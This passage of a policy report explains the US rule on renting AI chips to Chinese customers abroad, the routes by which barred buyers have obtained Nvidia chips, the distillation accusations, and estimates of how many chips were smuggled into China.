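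A later change of use can trigger the duty too. The cloud company in Munich would not need a licence to buy its chips for serving German customers, but would need one before renting 800 H100s to a Chinese firm two years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security places this duty on the data centre's owner or operator, or on whoever else makes the transfer. The duty applies even if that company bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

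BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a customer sees, because it considers them less of a security threat. It reviews licence applications for other uses case by case. Oddly, this means that a Chinese retailer that wants to own H200 chips in Frankfurt faces a presumption of denial, but BIS judges the application on its merits if a German provider wants to rent the retailer the same chips.

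Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". The rule also gives a conditional 30-day allowance for chips that were in transit when it took effect. Other parts of the rule, such as the licence requirement for five countries and the tighter checks on chip factories, concern diversion more than use.

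### How much computing is below the limit

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A customer can therefore rent up to 757 H100s without the provider needing a licence. A 758th would bring the total TPP to 12,000,656, which is over the limit. Fewer of the newer chips fit under the limit. One of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 Blackwell chips, has a TPP of about 2.88 million, so four racks are below the limit and five are above it.

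TPP is a measure of speed, and the amount of training a customer can do also depends on time. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Meta reported that it got 38% to 43% of the theoretical speed when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the customer would get:

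7.5 × 10^17 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

That is far too little to train a leading model from scratch. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025 and later rescinded, set its threshold for the most advanced models at 10^26 operations, about 43 times as much. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, more than 200 times as much. Leading developers now seldom publish such figures, but the largest training runs of late 2026 are probably bigger still.

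The limit looks less strict when applied to the efficient models Chinese developers are known for. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections but the same TPP. At that rate, 757 chips would have finished the training in about 153 days. V3 was one of the best open models when it came out, and a Chinese company could still train an equivalent model on rented chips in about five months without its provider needing a licence.

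The limit does not restrict how long a customer may rent, and the computing it allows will achieve more as training methods improve. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. If that continues, 12,000,000 TPP will do nearly three times as much useful training a year from now as it does today. BIS would have to keep lowering the limit to hold Chinese developers at the same level of capability.

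BIS also wants to restrict running advanced models, and running them may take fewer chips than training them. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that it was serving its main models to the public on an average of about 1,800 H800s. The limit would allow a provider to rent out about 40% of that capacity, enough for a substantial service or for a smaller number of military or intelligence users.

### One chip for every use

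The older end-use controls assume that a seller can notice signs of how an item will be used. For example, a rocket engineer asks for unusual materials, and a centrifuge plant needs particular valves. AI chips offer few such signs, because the same H100 can predict the weather or simulate the airflow around a missile. The maker generally doesn't know what happens to a chip after delivery.

A cloud provider can observe more than the chip's maker can, including how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network traffic they use. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks, while serving a model to the public creates demand that rises and falls with the time of day. Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could use such information to help governments oversee AI development.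 But these patterns show at most what sort of computation is running, not whether a model is for customer service or for analysing intercepted messages. A provider that inspected the code and data to find out would be reading its customers' trade secrets.

Section 744.24 largely avoids the problem by relying on things that a provider can check. The regulations call it an end-use control, but the nature of the work matters only for the recommender exception. Coverage depends on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered and how much computing power the customer gets. The section therefore covers a Chinese carmaker that trains driver-assistance software on 1,000 rented H100s, even if its purpose is harmless, but not a Chinese weapons designer that rents 300. The older rules apply to the designer only if somebody knows what it is doing.

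These proxies are easier to enforce than a test of purpose, and they fit BIS's aim of slowing China's AI industry as a whole. But companies may be able to avoid them by moving their headquarters or splitting their orders. The AI agent developer Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, and a similar move could take a customer outside the headquarters test. BIS partly anticipates this by telling data centres and chip exporters to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated data centres, keeping each order below the limit. Training one model across all five would be slow and awkward, and might make the data centres "linked", but the customer could easily use them for separate projects.

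BIS has also made it harder for sellers to claim ignorance. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, the rule presumes that an exporter knows of a forbidden use if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose its ownership. Under the ordinary standard, officials have to show that the seller ignored a warning. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must also identify their end users.

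Banks have started asking the same questions. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, describes delays or extra reviews for four loans, together worth $7.8 billion, to Asian data-centre companies with Chinese customers. For the largest, a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, Citigroup and JPMorgan drafted a clause making the borrower responsible for complying with US export controls, which could let lenders declare a default if it did not comply. A bank can't see what a model is for any better than a chipmaker can, but it can insist on knowing who the data centre's tenants are.

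The recommender exception brings back a difficulty that the rest of the section avoids, which is knowing what a customer runs on the chips. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, needs enormous computing power to choose videos and also develops some of China's leading language models. It could use the same chips for both, and the two kinds of software have been growing more alike. In 2024, Meta researchers described a recommender that had 1.5 trillion parameters and borrowed much of its design from language models. A provider that relies on the exception will probably have to accept ByteDance's word about what is running, or rent it chips under conditions strict enough to prevent other uses.

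### Industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, had complained in comments to BIS that the AI Diffusion Rule applied "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA 2025). Section 744.24 addresses part of that complaint because it has a size limit and exempts one major commercial use. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the section.

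Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the method of adding up rentals to be among the main subjects. Providers often connect their sites in different countries so that customers can move work between them, and under the rule many small rentals may then count as one large one. The firm suggests that providers consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. That would be expensive for a business whose efficiency depends on sharing equipment, but it would also make it harder for one Chinese customer to assemble a large cluster.

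The total also depends on whose computing is counted. BIS's introduction refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", which suggests a separate allowance for each customer, but Faisal describes a count across the whole site. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in one building, the provider needs a licence only if their computing is added together.

Providers have a stronger complaint about past deployments. Many of them signed contracts with Chinese customers while BIS was saying in published opinions that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR. Morrison Foerster says that the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of those arrangements. An operator that has kept the same chips and the same customers in its data centre since 2025 can reasonably ask what it has exported or transferred that would need a licence.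 BIS may be threatening "future export restrictions" to avoid this question, since it could deny the company new chips without proving that the old contracts broke the law. Morrison Foerster also advises operators to examine how the 90-day deadline fits with the exception for recommender systems.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The doubt about BIS's authority extends beyond old contracts. Congress wrote the Export Control Reform Act mainly to control the movement of items, and Stanciuc reported before the rule came out that it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud computing at all. BIS now has a reasonable argument that it can, because the rule ties the duty to the supply or transfer of chips. The argument is strongest for new shipments and weaker for chips that have been in the same building for years. A company that challenged it in court would have to show a plain violation of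 the Act, which the textile group Esquel failed to do.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this by adding remote access to the activities the government may control. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in 2025, arguing that cloud computing gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the existing restrictions. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but lapsed without a Senate vote. The House passed Lawler's bill in January 2026, according to 황, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its rule in November. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in a statement included in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

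The bill could still make a difference inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in a Virginia data centre. The same rental in Malaysia requires a licence.

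## How do barred buyers obtain chips through intermediaries?

A company that cannot get a licence for a chip may still get the chip from someone who can buy it without one. American prosecutors, BIS and journalists have described several ways this has happened since 2022. In all of them, the company that wants the chips does not appear in the paperwork, so a seller who checks the purchaser, the recipient and the declared end user against the Entity List finds no match.

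Listed companies such as Huawei have the strongest reason to buy this way, but unlisted Chinese companies also have one when they want advanced chips. The routes range from outright smuggling to rental contracts that were legal until November 2026:

| Route | Name on the order | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted affiliate | A subsidiary or sister of the barred company | Often legal for ordinary goods, but advanced chips need a licence if the ultimate parent is Chinese |
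| Front company or reseller | A small firm, sometimes with no other business | Illegal if controlled chips go on to China without a licence |
| Server buyer in a third country | A data-centre company that says it will use the servers itself | Illegal if the servers go on to China without a licence |
| Chip designer | An unlisted designer ordering chips from a factory as its own | Illegal if the chips are for a listed company that needs a licence |
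| Overseas landlord | A data-centre company that keeps the chips and rents them out | Legal until November 2026, and now needs a licence above a size limit |

### Affiliates

An affiliate of a listed company can often buy chips under its own name. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Inspur Group, the parent of one of China's largest server makers, on the Entity List in March 2023, but did not list six of its subsidiaries, including one in Taiwan, until March 2025. For those two years, suppliers could sell the subsidiaries anything that an ordinary Chinese company could buy without a licence, as long as Inspur Group had no part in the sale. The Affiliates Rule would cover subsidiaries that are at least half owned by listed companies, but BIS has extended the rule's suspension until 10 January 2027.

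Buying through a foreign subsidiary should not work for the most advanced chips, because the licence requirement has covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since 2023. Some sellers may have supplied them anyway. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) describes an anonymous paper that circulated in Washington in late May 2026, with a warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" for sales to these subsidiaries. Two days later, BIS published guidance confirming that the requirement still applied. Sellers may have been unsure whether it did, because BIS had announced a year earlier that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had rewritten the licensing provisions for these chips. Reuters thought the guidance suggested that Nvidia's best chips had been reaching Chinese AI companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia, but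 could not say how many.

### Front companies and resellers

A front company serves partly to keep the barred buyer's name off the order. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges in Florida against four people accused of conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China from September 2023 onwards. Prosecutors alleged that the group bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never dealt in property despite its name, and shipped them via Malaysia and Thailand. They said that about 400 A100 chips reached China and that agents stopped two later shipments of newer models.

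BIS's list of red flags includes orders that don't fit the buyer's business, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. A property company ordering AI chips would raise the same suspicion, but a computer reseller is harder to spot because it normally buys chips for other people. In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They admitted exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers at American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

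Front companies are cheap to set up, and adding one to the Entity List does little if it can close and reopen under another name. But an unknown firm will have trouble ordering thousands of servers, because manufacturers look more closely at their largest customers. A buyer who wants that many needs a more believable intermediary.

### Super Micro and the buyer in Bangkok

The largest prosecution so far concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, its Taiwan-based manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and an outside contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The three allegedly sold servers to customers in China through a Southeast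 Asian company that prosecutors called "Company-1". According to Reuters (2026), the servers allegedly went from the United States through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where handlers moved them into unmarked boxes and smuggled them into China.

Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of the servers went on to China, according to the news agency UNB. That is about a fifth of Company-1's $2.5 billion in orders, a total that news reports often mistake for the value of the diverted servers. The amount diverted could be much higher than $510 million.

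Super Micro ran three rounds of checks on Company-1, according to Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), which draws on the indictment. Super Micro audited Company-1 and paused shipments in October 2024 because its orders had grown rapidly. The compliance team briefly paused shipments again in April 2025 and ordered another review that August. Sun allegedly prepared for the August review by setting out dummy servers in warehouses, and Company-1 paid for an auditor's entertainment away from the site. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) adds that surveillance footage allegedly shows Sun and another man moving serial-number stickers from real equipment to the dummies. BIS asked Super Micro to stop all shipments to Company-1 a few days after the review.

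If the allegations are true, the audits failed because they only checked whether a building held the right number of labelled machines on a particular day. Super Micro also had a commercial reason to accept a reassuring answer, since Company-1 was at one point its eleventh most profitable customer.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). Patel lists the four counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, conspiracy to smuggle goods, conspiracy to defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and Patel reports that his trial has moved to March 2027. Chang has also pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

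The evidence for Company-1's identity is weaker. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company that helped create Siam AI, Thailand's national AI cloud provider. The same people said Alibaba was one of several final customers. The indictment names neither OBON nor Alibaba, US authorities have not publicly accused either of wrongdoing, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Alibaba denied having any business with OBON or Super Micro and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Siam AI said it was not involved. Bloomberg could not reach OBON, whose only listed telephone number no longer worked.

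If OBON was the buyer, it had a convincing cover story for any salesperson who asked about the end use, because a company building a country's AI infrastructure clearly needs thousands of servers.

Prosecutors in Singapore brought a similar case under fraud law because Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. In February 2025, they charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Two of the men were senior executives of Aperia Cloud Services, an official Nvidia partner. The authorities said the servers, worth about $390 million, had been sent on to Malaysia, but that they did not yet know whether Malaysia was the final destination. Because the alleged fraud was lying to the suppliers, prosecutors do not have to prove that any chips reached China.

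### A chip designer between TSMC and Huawei

Huawei designs its own AI chips but has difficulty finding a factory to make them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced processors, stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of the foreign direct product rule. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a chip that TSMC had made.

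That month, Reuters reported that the chip matched one TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

A chipmaker like TSMC manufactures chips from a customer's design file. It can learn a lot about a chip from the file, including its size and roughly how powerful it is, but not who will eventually put it in a product. Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time and sold its own AI processors, so an order for a large AI chip would not have looked strange.

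In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) listed 16 companies, including Sophgo, many of its affiliates and the Singaporean firm PowerAir. It gave them all a footnote 4 designation for supporting the development of advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes. On the same day, BIS tightened the checks that chip factories must make on their customers (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence*, 2025). The evidence connecting Sophgo's order with Huawei comes mainly from the TechInsights teardown and press reports about TSMC's inquiry.

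This route may have supplied more computing power than any smuggling ring. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of the Ascend chips. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, combines two of them, so two million would make about a million processors before allowing for defects. A smuggler would have to move 125,000 eight-chip servers across a border to deliver the same number.

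### The overseas landlord

A Chinese company that needs only computing power can rent chips located abroad. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Aivres, a Californian server maker, had sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems, containing about 2,300 Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat already had a customer for the chips, a Shanghai AI start-up called INF Tech.

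Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, owned about a third of Aivres. That stake did not prevent the sale because Aivres is an American company, which BIS cannot add to the list under its general listing power. The stake would also be too small to trigger the Affiliates Rule, even if the rule applied to American firms. Indosat is not Chinese, and INF Tech never possessed any of the chips. Each transaction appears to have been lawful on the facts the Journal reported.

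Under the November 2026 rule, Indosat now needs a licence by 17 February 2027 if INF Tech still uses all 32 racks. At about 2.88 million TPP each, the racks total about 92 million, nearly eight times the limit of 12 million.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, has also been at the centre of a dispute over leased chips. Leasing chips abroad was generally legal before the November rule, so to show a violation, investigators would need evidence of more than leasing, such as chips being moved to China.

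Compared with smuggling, renting also gives the customer working machines with the manufacturer's support, and nobody risks prison. Renting makes smuggling harder to detect as well. Chinese money and engineers at a Malaysian data centre would normally be a warning sign, but genuine Chinese tenants would be an innocent explanation for both.

### Megaspeed

The Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed International is the hardest case to classify. It legally rented computing power to Chinese customers, but US investigators suspect that it may also have diverted chips, which it denies. As of late November 2026, no charges against it were public.

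Megaspeed began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese video-game company, according to an October 2025 New York Times report. BIS gives "7Road International" as an alias in its listing. Megaspeed grew with the help of Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, traces Apex's funding of Megaspeed through corporate records that Bloomberg obtained. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to nearly $474 million in advance on 18 June. Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, as collateral, and began importing Nvidia chips within a week of the payment.

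A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment was a deposit on rented computing power. That is plausible because new cloud companies commonly wait for a guaranteed customer before buying chips. At about $35,000 per chip, including a share of the server, the deposit would have paid for around 13,500 chips. Alibaba could therefore finance a large purchase without being a party to it. The rules at the time required no licence as long as Megaspeed owned the chips and kept them outside China.

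Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling partly because news reports put its total imports at about 136,000 Nvidia chips, but an audit located only about 86,000 of them. The other 50,000 may have gone to China. The gap could also reflect chips in transit or storage, or customs records that count the same equipment twice as it moves between countries. Nvidia, which has an interest in the answer, later reported that substantially all of the chips had been identified. If correct, that would rule out most of the suspected diversion, but it would not establish who had been using the chips.

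The official chronology comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), issued on 17 November:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible export violations after noticing suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.
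- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The government rarely comments on open investigations, but it did so in the Megaspeed case because its handling of the case had been criticised. 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, summarises a New York Times report that Commerce halted its inquiry in 2025 and passed the matter to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators, citing approval from senior Commerce officials. Commerce replied that those officials had not interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department. Such requests are common when a criminal case overlaps with an administrative one, so the pause alone is weak evidence of improper influence.

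Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate the reports about its business.

BIS filed the listing on 23 November 2026. Besides Apex, it covers three companies with Megaspeed in their names; Speedmatrix; MSFusion, another Malaysian company; and Swiftdata, the Singaporean company that now owns Megaspeed. Singapore is investigating too. Bot Mutiny reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said he did not want the country to be "used and abused as a conduit" around American controls.

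Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, but a company's private no-sell list doesn't bind other sellers. Until BIS acted, a server maker or second-hand dealer in Singapore could have checked the Entity List, not found Megaspeed on it, and sold to the company in good faith.

### Distillation

Distillation transfers some of an AI model's abilities without moving any chips. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The method is common and not illegal in itself. AI companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use by competitors in their terms of service.

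On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and it described services that resold access through networks of such accounts. As with a front company, the customer name the provider saw was not the real user's.

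Export controls do little to prevent access to American models through false accounts. An ordinary chatbot answer is not on the Commerce Control List, BIS has not generally treated the remote use of software as an export, and the November 2026 rule does not restrict what an American model may answer. End-use controls depend on what the provider knows, and a provider deceived about a customer's identity will seldom know of a forbidden use. Adding the six companies to the Entity List would make it harder for them to buy hardware, but their access to American models would still depend mostly on the providers' terms and on how well the providers detect false accounts.

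Limits on computing power do not help much either, because training on the answers takes so little of it. Suppose that each of the 16 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Training takes roughly six operations per token for every parameter in use, and DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. One pass through all the answers would take:

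6 × 37 billion × 16 billion ≈ 3.6 × 10^21 operations

At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, the 757 H100s that a Chinese company may rent without its provider needing a licence could do this in a little over three hours. The company would still need a capable model to start from, and building one takes hundreds of times as much computing. Distillation therefore makes a lead in chips less valuable, but companies still need chips.

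Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, two months before the agencies published their accusation.

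## How many restricted chips reach Chinese users anyway?

Smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate, puts the chips' combined computing power at about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of all the AI computing power China had. The real figure could be less than half or more than twice that. Researchers have to infer it from court cases, journalists' interviews, power capacity and customs records, all of which are incomplete.

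Nvidia used to deny that its chips were being diverted, but the dispute is now about how many are. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to Fortune, he argued that the hardware was too large to smuggle easily, since a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. A newer system of the same kind, a GB300 rack with 72 chips, has since appeared at a data centre in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026)).

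### Counting from cases

The most cautious method is to count only chips named in documents. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Few smugglers write the model of a banned chip on a customs form, and C4ADS thinks these numbers almost certainly understate the trade.

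Epoch AI starts from a larger set of allegations and tries to correct for what they miss. It measures chips in H100 equivalents, based on 8-bit computing speed, so that one of Nvidia's newer B200s counts as more than two. The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the diversions alleged in indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025. They come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents.
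2. Reduce the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. For example, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case got there.
3. Divide by the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%.

The result is about 530,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

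The third step, which adjusts for undetected smuggling, affects the estimate most. If 150,000 H100 equivalents remain after the second step and a quarter of smuggling is detected, the true total is 600,000. If 10% is detected, the total is 1.5 million, and if 80% is detected, it is less than 190,000. Nobody knows the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI based its central assumption partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

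Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also make up nearly 90% of the starting total. Leaving out Megaspeed, whose chips Nvidia says it has largely accounted for, would cut the total from 282,000 to about 171,000. Other reporting suggests a higher total. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than the total number of chips in Epoch AI's database. The report relies on two people who know her, and some of the chips may be ones Megaspeed bought.

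Epoch AI made a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for bigger dealers between April and July 2025, when the H20 needed a licence and the Financial Times reported that one dealer had sold almost $400 million of chips. It then added about a fifth for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This gives about 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

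Combining the two estimates gives the headline figure of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Their overlap is only somewhat reassuring, because the ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. Both estimates also depend on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find.

Earlier estimates add only limited support because they share many assumptions with Epoch AI's. Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their figure through 2025 and got 452,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's dealer model also follows their method. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent models. Measured in actual chips rather than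 H100 equivalents, its central estimate is about 466,000. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, compares a similar number with one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

### Comparing shipments with data centres

Chips need buildings and electricity, so if a country imports more chips than its data centres can run, the rest have probably been stored or sent elsewhere. Grunewald applies this reasoning to the Super Micro case, in which $2.5 billion of servers reportedly went to a company in Bangkok. Those servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred.

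SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip supply chain, does the same for the whole world. It tracks where AI chips are made and where they go, and says it has consistently found more chips leaving the producing countries than known data centres outside China can account for. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) concluded in November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure excludes chips Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, such as the H20.

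Turning gigawatts into chips requires an assumption about how much power each chip uses. The Super Micro case gives one. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in those servers, so 100 megawatts works out at 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling:

1,500,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.25 kilowatts per chip = 1.2 million chips

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives a figure of "up to 1.5 million" chips, which implies one kilowatt per chip for 1.5 gigawatts of power. A B200 draws about that much by itself, but Nvidia's eight-chip B200 server can draw 14.3 kilowatts, or nearly 1.8 per chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run only about 840,000 chips.

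The middle figure of 1.2 million chips is about two and a half times Epoch AI's central estimate and slightly above the top of its range, 1.1 million. However, SemiAnalysis published its figure more than ten months after the end of the period Epoch AI covered, and smugglers presumably moved more chips in that time. The lower conversion is well within Epoch AI's range.

The weakness of this method is that it subtracts one large number from another. Chips in a data centre that SemiAnalysis has missed, or in a warehouse waiting for a power connection, can be miscounted as chips in China. The figure comes from a paid product, the Accelerator Model, so most outsiders can't check the subtraction. SemiAnalysis advertises the product alongside the claim, and a striking number helps sales. But its customers pay for accuracy, and the firm is not campaigning for tighter controls across the board, since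 Patel and colleagues argue that letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad has benefits for the United States.

### Comparing countries' trade records

A shipment between two countries should appear as an export in one country's customs records and an import in the other's. When chips are smuggled, the records may not match. The exporter has good reason to hide the destination, but the Chinese importer has less reason to hide the arrival, since selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China.

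Juniewicz found such a mismatch for Epoch AI in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted entirely of AI servers, it would represent about 90,000 chips at the $35,000 per chip assumed earlier.

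The gap between Taiwan's and China's records is far wider. *No Red Flags*, a second SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), reports that the value of servers China records from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records sending. It explains that China records the country of origin, while Taiwan records the country it ships to. If a Taiwanese factory sends a server to Malaysia and a dealer there sends it on to Shenzhen, Taiwan correctly records an export to Malaysia, and China correctly records an import from Taiwan.

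The gap therefore shows that goods took an indirect route, as many lawful goods do. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that the customs code also covers general-purpose servers, which need no licence for most Chinese buyers. Licensed H200s may also be in the gap, because they have to ship from the United States. If they travel in servers, Taiwan would record an export to the United States and China would record an import from Taiwan, just as with a smuggled server.

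Customs records also differ for reasons unrelated to chips. The New York Fed attributes part of the long-running mismatch between American and Chinese trade figures to underreporting of US imports from China. The ratio of 75 also doesn't measure the amount, since it could be large simply because Taiwan sends so few servers directly to China.

Prices are better evidence that AI chips are involved. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of the servers recorded for Indonesia and Malaysia by the number of units and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000, after a steep rise in 2026. A server with eight of Nvidia's recent chips costs about that much, while ordinary servers cost a small fraction of it. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the suspicious trade visible in public statistics was worth roughly $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips.

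A high price shows that a machine is an AI server but not where it ends up, since it costs the same whether it stays in Malaysia or moves on. The figures that first drew attention to the route have the same problem. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported Taiwanese data showing that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of AI and graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, up from $4.88 billion in all of 2024. Malaysia was building data centres quickly, and buyers may have rushed to import chips before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect that May. Some of the chips probably went on to China, but the import totals can't show how many.

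### Licensed and rented chips

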